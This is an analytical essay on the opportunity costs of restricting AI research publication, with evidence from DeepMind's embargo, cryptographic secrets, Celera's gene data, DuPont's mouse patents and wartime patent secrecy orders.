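# The opportunity costs of restricting publication of AI research

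## What AI researchers withhold, and why

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers share their work mostly as papers, which they post online and present at conferences, often with the code and data behind them. But they withhold some results. A company may delay a paper for six months so that competitors can't copy the method. A university group may publish its paper but leave out the step that would help a fraudster. A publication restriction is any decision or rule that keeps all or part of a research result from the public, temporarily or permanently.

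Restrictions can prevent harm and protect a business, but they also have drawbacks. Other researchers cannot build on a method they have never seen, patients and customers wait longer for whatever it would have made possible, the engineers who defend computer systems may miss a warning, and nobody outside the laboratory can check whether the result is true. Economists use the term opportunity cost for the benefit a person gives up by not taking the best alternative. When a laboratory withholds a result, the alternative is to publish it in full at once, and the opportunity cost is the good that full publication would have done. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody finds out that an unpublished method would have led to a better drug ten years later, whereas a published method that helps a criminal leaves a victim and perhaps leads to a news story.

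### What a publication contains

A laboratory that has built a program that imitates a given person's voice, for example, can disclose at least five things about it: the fact that it works, the method, the code that implements the method, the training data, and the trained weights. From the announcement alone, rivals learn that the attempt is worth making. The description of the method can range from a loose paragraph to pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the algorithm in nearly plain language. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds, so someone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. The laboratory can withhold any of these and release the rest, or it can impose an embargo, a fixed delay before a finished result may appear.

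*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes openness as a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The less a group discloses, the more skill and computing power others need to recreate the capability. Withholding details therefore hinders honest researchers as well as criminals.

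The same report described partial withholding that a casual reader would miss. Some groups released an algorithm's source code but not its hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. Without them, the code may not work well. Other groups described everything except one part of how they prepared the data. Such papers look open and count as open in a simple tally of publications.

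Withholding code appears to make AI research harder to reproduce. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a team tried to reproduce 22 AI papers. The team succeeded with six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, but with only five of the fifteen that shared data alone. The sample is far too small to establish the size of the gap, but its direction is unsurprising because software is hard to rebuild from a written description.

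Withholding knowledge is different from withholding a model. A company can sell millions of people access to a model over the internet without telling them how it works, and a laboratory can explain a method in full but keep the trained weights to itself. Withholding a model deprives would-be users of a tool, while withholding knowledge leaves other researchers with less to build on. Releasing weights does share some knowledge, since outsiders can study the model by running it and taking it apart, but the weights don't come with an account of how the developer produced them.

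Machine-learning researchers favour sharing methods more openly than trained models. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in autumn 2019 to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three aspects of research, drawn at random from a list of seven. For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the highest rating, which was that researchers must share it every time. Only 22% chose that rating for the trained model. Code and training data fell in between, as things researchers should be encouraged but not required to release.

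### Motives for withholding

One reason researchers withhold results is that others could misuse them. Much AI research is dual-use, meaning that it can help or harm. A voice imitator could give a speaking voice to someone who has lost theirs, but a scammer could also use it to impersonate a pensioner's grandson on the phone. Computer security offers a precedent for withholding results, since people who discover a flaw in important software commonly tell the maker first and publish once the maker has had a chance to fix it. In 2019, OpenAI cited malicious uses when it initially withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2.

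If AI companies are racing towards systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe, each published advance speeds up all of them, so a laboratory might also withhold its work to avoid adding to the pace. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the journalist Celina Zhao that she would welcome a race towards AI that cures cancer, but doesn't think this is the race under way. Zhao's article for the journal *Science* is quoted at length in (Roughly) Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. Pierson thinks that secret and published research both risk accelerating dangerous models. Withholding research reduces that risk only if it slows the field as a whole. If it slows only a company's rivals, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial secrecy.

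The remaining motive is commercial. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling the drug. AI companies have mostly found that disclosure earns them little, as Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas explained to Zhao. The standard cautionary example is the transformer, the design that underlies today's large language models. Eight researchers published it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* counts that paper among Google's pivotal contributions to the field. OpenAI built its GPT models on the design, and when ChatGPT appeared, Google declared an internal "code red" and reorganised to catch up. Google had patented parts of the technology, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told Zhao, "I don't think anybody's paying Google for that."

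Motives for withholding research overlap, and an outsider usually can't tell which of them decided a given case. Brundage and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, in a report that also asked whether researchers should publish less. They wrote that when AI researchers of the time withheld results, the usual reason was intellectual property, such as the fear that someone else would get to the next result first. They warned that a company might cite misuse to justify more secrecy than safety required, when its real concern was its competitive position. Three of the report's authors then worked at OpenAI, so the warning did not come only from the industry's critics. They proposed that anyone who restricts publication state the reasons publicly, so that others can judge them.

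This remedy is sensible but has an obvious limit, because the people best placed to judge whether a paper is dangerous would need to read it. Withholding a paper deprives later researchers of the same thing whether the motive is safety or commercial advantage, but the motive does affect the benefit to weigh against that loss. Protection from a real danger benefits the public, whereas a commercial lead mainly benefits the company that holds it.

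### From open publication to the DeepMind embargo

Openness was the norm in machine learning when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They found much of the new research online, in papers that offered anything from a rough outline of a system to its complete source code. They said this openness let researchers build on one another's work and quickly apply theoretical advances.

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, most respondents supported sharing all aspects of their work. Yet 59% also agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat, that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, which the survey defined as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing a piece of work. This is milder than withholding, since a review can end in full publication. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly in their views on sharing, although the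 sample leaned somewhat towards academics and left out people in companies who never published at the conferences it was drawn from. Still, if company researchers held roughly the same ideals as their university colleagues, the secrecy that followed probably did not come from their own convictions.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is the best-known case of that secrecy. It produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft, Stanford or Berkeley, according to an analysis by the search company Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers that it considered strategically sensitive. Generative-AI systems produce text, images and the like, and are the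 products over which Google and OpenAI compete.

The embargo seems to be the milder part of the policy, since DeepMind also refused to release some papers at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Researchers said that DeepMind had withheld findings that showed Google's own models performing poorly, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Customers and regulators would want to read both kinds of findings, and neither kind would give a rival a new technique.

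According to the Financial Times, one researcher then at DeepMind could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. All these accounts come from one Financial Times article, whose sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes. The sources described a commercial motive, saying that the changes aimed to protect the company's edge in AI.

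Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily. AlphaFold is a questionable example, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI, not biology.

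The policy may also have hurt DeepMind's hiring. Scientists like to publish, so a laboratory that lets them has an advantage in recruiting. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks the movements of AI staff, calculated that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing fits, but the hiring figures can't separate the effect of the embargo from that of other factors. Current and former employees who spoke to Nolan also pointed to large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the lure of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public.

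### How much goes unpublished

One laboratory's rules do not show how common withholding has become. The broadest attempt to find out is a July 2026 preprint (a paper posted before peer review) by John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how science works, and his colleagues. Ioannidis had a good record with this kind of question. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a celebrated blood-testing company, had hardly any peer-reviewed research behind it, and the company later turned out to have faked its data.

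The team identified all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. It then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints on which a company researcher was first or last author, the positions that usually mark a leading role. The search turned up 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed. Zhao's account, in (Roughly) Daily, gives the main findings:

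- More than half of the companies had never produced a single qualifying paper.
- All of them together accounted for about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025.
- The top 5% of companies drew more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone drew nearly 40%.
- OpenAI employed roughly 4,500 people, of whom eight had written five or more qualifying papers.
- Companies based in China consistently published more than those based in the United States.

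These figures show that the companies publish little, but don't establish that they withhold much. A firm that sells software built on other people's models may have no discovery to report. The rule about first and last authors also excludes papers on which company staff played a supporting part. Because unicorns are by definition private companies, the study excludes Google and Meta, which have produced much of the field's published research.

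Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, raised the more basic objection that the study did not track blog posts and technical reports. AI companies have moved much of their reporting there from journals, a change he calls "blogification". Ghosh thinks the venue matters little compared with whether a company has released enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it. That seems the right test, and applying it could move the study's numbers in either direction. A blog post with working code and complete data is a real publication that the study missed, but counting a post with only a few impressive charts would make a secretive company look open.

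Conference records provide a different kind of evidence, which includes the large public companies. Coakley and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, recording what each paper shared and whether at least one author worked in industry. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since, so the decline began well before the news of DeepMind's embargo. But the conferences grew tenfold over the decade, from 1,206 papers a year to 12,026. The share could therefore have fallen because academic work increased, even if companies published as many papers as before.

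Meanwhile, published papers became far more open. In 2014, 11% of the experimental papers shared both code and data; by 2024, 64% did. The criterion for sharing code was loose, since a paper only had to mention a link, but no plausible correction would erase a rise of that size. Papers with industry authors improved too. Before 2018 they lagged behind purely academic papers in documenting their experiments, but from then on they more often outdid them.

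Coakley and colleagues suggest an explanation that reconciles this with the shrinking industry share. As AI has become more profitable, companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. The papers they still send to conferences may be essentially academic research, by people with academic habits, and they can attach the code because it no longer gives them an edge. If so, published papers have become a poor guide to what companies withhold, and a study of those papers cannot count the results that companies most want to keep to themselves.

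## How to measure what is lost when a result is withheld

The opportunity cost of restricting a result is the benefit outsiders would get from full publication minus the benefit they get under the restriction. Estimating it requires comparing two scenarios that are identical until the day the result is ready. In one, the laboratory publishes in full that day. In the other, it restricts publication, and everyone outside works without the result until the restriction ends or somebody else finds the same thing. Even a complete list of withheld results would not be enough to measure this cost, because most papers matter little and a competitor may publish the same idea a month later.

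To estimate the opportunity cost of withholding a result, an evaluator compares what happened with what would have happened if the result had been published. The latter is a counterfactual, which the evaluator has to construct from guesses about what people would have done. The estimate leaves out any harm publication would have caused, such as helping a fraudster. That harm is a reason for the restriction, to weigh against the opportunity cost once both are known.

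The opportunity cost of withholding a result is easy to confuse with the cost of reviewing it and the researcher's loss of credit. A laboratory that reviews papers before release pays for the reviewers' time, even if every paper passes. If the review delays a paper by three weeks, the delay counts towards the opportunity cost, but the salaries don't. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption method in 1973 that now protects online payments. He waited 24 years for public recognition, as he recalled in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Three researchers at MIT found the method later, and it bears their initials, RSA. The credit Cocks lost isn't part of the opportunity cost, because the method protects online shoppers equally well whoever is credited with it.

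### What a delay takes away

Let b(t) be the benefit per month that outsiders get from a result t months after its publication. An embargo of length d does more than wipe out the benefits of the embargo months. The first users start d months late, so the papers that build on their work come late too, and so do the products that build on those papers. The whole stream shifts. Someone who adds up benefits to a fixed horizon H, say ten years from now, will find that the public has received only the first H − d months of the stream. The loss L is the part that no longer fits:

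L = ∫ b(t) dt, from t = H − d to t = H

Suppose a method brings outsiders $1 million a month in its first year, $2 million a month in its second, and so on up to $10 million a month in its tenth. Over ten years that makes $660 million. If the laboratory holds the method back for a year, outsiders get only the first nine years of benefits in that period, or $540 million. The embargo costs them $120 million, although counting only the embargo year would put the loss at $12 million.

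In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to the entire future of humanity. He measures the value of any change as the area between two curves, one with the change and one without. Moving all progress forward by a short time adds a slice at the end of the curve and skips a slice at the start, so the gain is roughly the final level minus the present level, multiplied by the time saved. A delay reverses the sign. For a single unpublished result, the present level is zero because nobody outside benefits yet, so only the slice at the end remains.

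The formula assumes that a result becomes more valuable because people learn to use it and build on it. If the method above instead becomes more valuable each year only because computers get cheaper, a public that receives it a year late can catch up at once and gain $2 million a month in the second year, the same as without the delay. The loss is then the $12 million. Most real cases probably lie between a full shift and a full catch-up, and in this example the estimated loss differs tenfold between the two.

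*The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth 2001) shows how such a calculation works in practice, though for a release rather than a restriction. In 1977 the American standards agency now called NIST published DES, a cipher designed at IBM that anyone could use without paying royalties. Government secrecy had kept this kind of technology from the commercial market. Leech and Chinworth compared what happened with what they assumed would have happened without NIST. They assumed that industry would have agreed on its own standard three or six years later, and that in the meantime banks would have handled most of their electronic transactions on paper, at greater expense.

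The standard's net benefit, valued in 2000, came to $345 million with a lag of three years and $1.19 billion with a lag of six. Doubling the delay more than tripled the loss because electronic banking was growing so fast. By the study's estimates, the average small bank processed about 22,000 electronic withdrawals in 1977 and 90,000 in 1982. Leech and Chinworth counted only the savings made during the lag, which assumes a full catch-up afterwards. Assuming a full shift instead would have produced larger figures.

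The assumed lag is the weak point. Leech and Chinworth tried to survey the makers of encryption equipment, but the companies could not say what they would have done decades earlier. People in banking and encryption guessed anywhere from six months to six years, and the study used three years and six, from the upper part of that range. In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had a similar doubt about NIST's estimate for the successor to DES. He did not quite believe that the benefits ran to billions of dollars, because he thought that without the standard, he and his colleagues would have come up with alternatives that people would have accepted.

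### When somebody else finds it

Schneier's objection applies to almost any withheld result. If other people can find and publish the result, the restriction may end earlier than the laboratory intended.

Suppose a method is worth a steady $10 million a month to outsiders, and its inventors withhold it for six months. Each month there is a 20% chance that somebody else rediscovers it and publishes at the end of that month. The public always loses the first month's value. It loses the second month's value only if nobody published at the end of the first, which has a probability of 80%. That probability falls to 64% for the third month and eventually to 33% for the sixth. Together with the 100% for the first month, these probabilities add up to an expected delay of 3.69 months, so the expected loss is $36.9 million. With no chance of rediscovery, it would be $60 million.

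If the monthly chance of rediscovery is p and the embargo lasts n months, the expected delay is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p months. If the inventors never publish, it is 1/p.

| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Expected loss, six-month embargo | Expected loss, permanent secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 million | no limit |
| 5% | $53.0 million | $200 million |
| 20% | $36.9 million | $50 million |
| 50% | $19.7 million | $20 million |

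The public loses far more from permanent secrecy than from a short embargo if the result is unlikely to be rediscovered, but only a little more if rediscovery is likely. The results that matter most in measuring this loss are therefore those that nobody else is about to find.

The calculation understates the opportunity cost because it assumes that rediscovery takes no effort and fully ends the loss. People who find a result again spend months on it that they could have spent on something new, and the loss continues unless they publish. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government, and both are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The announcement gives defenders a reason to move quickly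 to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses, but the second discovery doesn't help a cryptographer who wants to study the methods. A hostile government that found the same weaknesses would presumably keep quiet too. Withholding the methods would then no longer keep them from an enemy, but outside researchers would still lack them.

The chance of rediscovery also changes over time. Once rivals learn that something works, they have a better idea of where to look. DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 model four months after OpenAI unveiled o1 without explaining how it was trained. AI may also be speeding up rediscovery. According to Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, a graduate student at MIT and two professors at the University of California submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart in July 2026. Both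 papers credited the core ideas to the same OpenAI model. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a question about the limits of algebraic computation that dates from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026) compared the two in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and Anthropic's gives a somewhat stronger bound. If Anthropic had kept its proof secret, mathematicians would have lost only the improvement in the bound, at least until someone improved on OpenAI's proof.

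These coincidences probably exaggerate how quickly a typical withheld result is rediscovered. Valiant's conjecture was famous, and one researcher from each of the July teams had heard the same open question at the same institute that month. A result that answers a question nobody else has asked may stay hidden much longer. Coincidences are also easier to notice than withheld results that nobody rediscovers, since two proofs on one day make news.

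### Two secrets from cryptography

Cryptography offers rare cases in which the dates of both the secret discovery and the public one are known, because government cryptographers have occasionally admitted to keeping results secret for decades.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces had to manage vast quantities of these keys. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ proved that sharing a key was unnecessary in principle, provided that the recipient took part in the encryption. Cocks supplied a practical method on 20 November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis lists these dates alongside those of the public discoveries.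 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the general idea, now known as public-key cryptography, in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman issued essentially the same method as Cocks's on 4 April 1977.

GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it began to put the old papers on the internet. Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The public waited about six years for the idea and three years and four months for the practical method, so the calculation should use these delays rather than the 24 years before GCHQ's disclosure.

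The delay probably did little harm. GCHQ seriously considered using Cocks's method but decided that it was too expensive, "quite correctly at the time", as he told Chalkdust. It would have needed special-purpose hardware and still run very slowly. Few people outside governments then had a professional interest in cryptography, and the great demand came later, with online payments. Those depended on cheap computers and the internet, neither of which depended on Cocks's result, so this looks much more like a catch-up than a shift.

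The delay may have set academic work back by several years. Outsiders made better use of the idea than its first inventors did. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, had not occurred to GCHQ. (He also argues that the agency did not see its invention as a way to manage keys, but this seems inconsistent with Ellis's history, which begins with the armed forces' trouble managing keys.) Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. If Ellis had been free to publish in 1970, outsiders might have started working on the idea up to six years sooner.

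The other secret, a way of breaking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis, lasted longer. An attacker gets a machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how each pair of outputs differs. When the attacker compares two messages step by step, the unknown key cancels out at the point where the cipher mixes it in. Some differences then turn up more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can gradually work out the key from them.

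IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and built DES to resist it, but they did not publish their reasons. Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM kept them secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA). The technique worked against many ciphers, and disclosing it would have weakened the United States' lead in cryptography. Bert den Boer publicly used some of the same ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989, but he too kept the technique to himself at first. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew of it, and papers by Eli Biham and Shamir soon followed.

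People who used DES lost little when IBM withheld what it knew. IBM had already used that knowledge to protect the cipher, and an attack on the full cipher would still have required the target's own machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. Users would have had the same protection if IBM had published, so it counts neither for nor against withholding.

Designers elsewhere could not test their ciphers for the weakness without knowing the attack. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed that it applies to a variety of ciphers built like DES. FEAL is the clearest example. According to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, FEAL prompted the original version of their attack. If IBM had published in the 1970s, NTT could have tried the attack on FEAL before proposing the cipher. The silence also fed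 a rumour that DES contained a deliberate trap door, and Coppersmith wrote his account partly to dispel it. He had helped to design DES and admitted to strong opinions about it, but how well the cipher resisted the public attacks supports his account.

Nobody can reliably estimate the dollar cost of those sixteen years. It must have been higher than the cost of the gap in public-key cryptography, because companies were designing and selling ciphers throughout and could have used the knowledge immediately.

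### Benefits deferred and benefits lost

A designer who learned about differential cryptanalysis in 1990 could use it from then on, so the secrecy only delayed the benefit to that designer's later work. But suppose an intelligence agency had used the technique in 1985 to read a company's messages. Later publication could not make those messages private again, so the benefit of protecting them was permanently lost.

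Whether a delay defers benefits or destroys them depends partly on what ends them. Ord distinguishes an end date fixed by outside events from one that the delay also pushes back. A method that stays useful for ten years after publication will still provide ten years of use if it is embargoed, only later. Economists would usually discount the later benefits somewhat. At a rate of 3% a year, a one-year delay reduces their present value by a little under 3%. But if new hardware will make the method useless in 2030 regardless, each month of embargo means one less month of use.

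Totals can also hide losses to particular people. If a treatment arrives a year late and stays in use a year longer, it may save the same number of patients, but it won't have saved those who died during the delay.

When scientists cannot get a result, they may postpone follow-on research, or they may move to another subject and never return. Research on the human genes that the company Celera had kept proprietary, for instance, still lagged after the data became free. Even a small permanent loss of research can outweigh the delay itself. In the $10 million example, suppose the embargo permanently drives away researchers whose work would have supplied 5% of the benefit, or $500,000 a month. Over the roughly 116 months that remain of a ten-year horizon after the expected delay, that adds $58 million to the $36.9 million lost to the delay.

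## How secrecy affects later research: evidence from genes, mice and wartime patents

The 5% loss in the last example was an assumption. Economists have estimated such losses for real restrictions outside AI by measuring follow-on research, which is work that builds on an earlier result. They could not randomly assign restrictions, so they relied on natural experiments, which are events that restricted some results but not similar ones.

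### Why one missing result can hold up many others

Research is cumulative, so when one result is unavailable, the results that depend on it are delayed. Once geneticists have sequenced a gene, they can look for variants that cause a disease, and once they have found one, a company can develop a test for it.

Suppose that each result is worth $1 million to its direct users and leads, on average, to 0.5 further results that nobody would otherwise have reached. Those results lead to others at the same rate, so the first result is worth $1 million + $0.5 million + $0.25 million + … = $2 million. If each result led to 0.8 others, the total would be $5 million. The total includes only later results that depend on the first, so for a method with many substitutes it is close to the method's direct value.

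In principle, the owner of a result could avoid most of this loss by selling licences to everyone who could use it. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, uses an imaginary negotiation to explain why such deals fail. The drug company Pfizer has an idea for a diagnostic test based on a gene whose data the company Celera owns. To get a licence, Pfizer has to describe the idea, and Celera could then develop the test itself. Celera also doesn't know what the test would cost to develop, so it may ask for too much. Celera couldn't do all the work in-house either, because its scientists would not think of every use. Unpublished methods are even harder to license, because nobody can ask for a licence to a method they have never heard of.

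### Results that people could read but not freely use

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to sequence, or read, all human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories had to post their data on an open website within 24 hours. In 1998 a company, Celera, set out to finish first. Both published drafts in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing. Its draft contained 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Celera controlled the data on each gene until the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 for 1,047 genes and in 2003 for the other 635.

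Celera did not keep these genes secret. Anyone who agreed not to redistribute the data or use them commercially could view them on its website or order a free DVD. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research and publish what they found. But drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the same genes would be free by 2003.

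Williams compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that entered the public domain in 2001. She counted the papers that linked each gene to a human trait or disease, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. The last column of the table shows the gap after she adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 and, in one version, for the gene's position on the genome.

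| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes | Adjusted gap, as a share of the average for all genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 12–15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 28–35% |
| A firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

The adjustment matters because part of the public project deliberately targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising from the start. Williams summarizes her estimates as a 20 to 30% fall in research and product development. That range is close to her estimate for diagnostic tests but higher than her adjusted estimate for papers.

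Earlier papers are an imperfect guide to a gene's promise, so Williams made two further checks. The first followed each gene over time. A gene's promise doesn't change on the day it becomes free, so a jump in research at that point probably comes from the end of Celera's terms. While Celera held a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, a difference equal to 45% of the average. Papers increased in the first year of free access and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had been holding back finished papers until the terms lapsed, the number of papers would have jumped and then fallen.

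For the second check, she left out all other genes and compared those that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it became free, so the timing was close to random. Scientists soon published on both groups at about the same rate. But by 2009 the 2003 group had still not caught up in known links to traits, and its shortfall was consistent with a permanent delay of one year. This looks more like the full shift described earlier than a quick catch-up.

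Academics held back even though Celera's terms allowed them to do research. Williams found that some were unsure what the terms meant. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many biologists at the time also hoped to commercialise their work, which would have required a licence.

The study's main weakness is that some of the missing research may have moved to other genes. If a laboratory dropped a Celera gene and studied a free one instead, science lost only the difference in value between the two projects. Comparing the genes counts this switch twice, as a loss for one gene and a gain for the other. Williams calculates that about 40 more diagnostic tests would have existed by 2009 if Celera's genes had done as well as the rest. That figure is probably too high, since it also ignores how unpromising many of those genes were.

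A dispute over laboratory mice gives a better idea of who stays away. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. The Oncomouse method inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer and other diseases, and Cre-lox switches off a gene in a chosen organ. DuPont's licence required annual reports on experiments' progress, limited the exchange of mice between academics, and gave the company a share of revenue from any resulting product. Scientists could avoid these terms by building their own mice, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents, according to an early draft of *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008). The University of Utah, by contrast, never enforced its patent on a comparable method, which produces "knock-out" mice.

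In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to give academics free and simple licences, first for Cre-lox and then for the Oncomouse. DuPont kept its rights over commercial uses (NIH, *OncoMouse® Agreement*). Murray and colleagues (2009) traced citations up to 2006 for 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered 130 of these mice. Citations to papers on those mice rose by 30% relative to papers on knock-out mice, the main comparison group. The rise was 22% in the first three years after a two-year transition and 43% after that.

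Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had cited it rose by 13%, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. The citing papers also covered more new topics, judging by their keywords. So the restriction had slowed the people already using these mice and also kept out others, who would have taken the research in directions that the first group did not pursue.

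The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2008 draft, which used a somewhat different sample, the estimated overall rise was 21%. For the Cre-lox mice alone, the estimate rose from 18% to 47% between the two drafts, and the later figure is based on only 28 Cre-lox papers. Some scientists had also shared mice without a licence before the agreements and may have preferred not to disclose this in print, so part of the rise could be due to more candid citation.

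### Results that people could not read

Geneticists knew what Celera and DuPont had, but inventors in the Second World War often did not know what was being kept from them. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in 25 of those it received. The inventions included work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Applicants could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months.

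*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to study follow-on invention, measured by how often later patents cited the secret ones. Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so a direct comparison of secret and open patents would have been misleading. Gross therefore compared secret and open patents from the same technical class and year, and examined whether the gap in citations depended on how long the secrecy had lasted.

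Across all the patents, inventions that had stayed secret for years were as likely to be cited eventually as those that had been secret for months. The length of secrecy made a difference only among applicants who had no contract with the government's wartime research office. In that group, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, which had stayed secret longer, relative to comparable open patents.

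An effect that appears in only one subgroup calls for caution, but Gross has a plausible explanation. Contractors could, for instance, ask for permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, so their inventions were less completely hidden. Two comparisons also support him. The effect does not appear for patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open. It is also absent from inventors' citations of their own earlier patents, as expected, since a secrecy order could not hide an invention from its inventor. However, the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so any earlier follow-on inventions are missing from the records.

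Gross also found that the secrecy worked. He took 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war and traced their use in other patents and in Google's scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones. Then their use jumped and stayed higher. Words from patents that officials had considered making secret but left open showed no such jump in the books. Other kinds of secrecy were also relaxed when the war ended, so the patent orders may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding helps explain how the orders held back later research, which they could not have done if everybody had already known about the inventions.

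If hiding patents slows invention, publishing them sooner should speed it up. Gross cites a study by Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu of a policy change that brought publication forward. He groups it with other recent studies of access to patents, which together found gains in local patenting, citations and licensing. But he reports that legal scholars doubt whether inventors learn much from patents. Lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible, and inventors have reasons to avoid reading them. The wartime orders forbade applicants to disclose their inventions in any form, so they restricted much more than access to patents.

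The First World War interrupted the exchange of knowledge between whole scientific communities. From 1914, journals from Germany and its allies reached Britain, France and the United States late. Before the war, a German chemistry journal usually arrived at Harvard 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Conferences also stopped or excluded one side during the war, and scientists on the winning side then boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

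*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. The share going to enemy papers published before the war did not fall as much, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new papers and were not just refusing to cite them out of patriotism.

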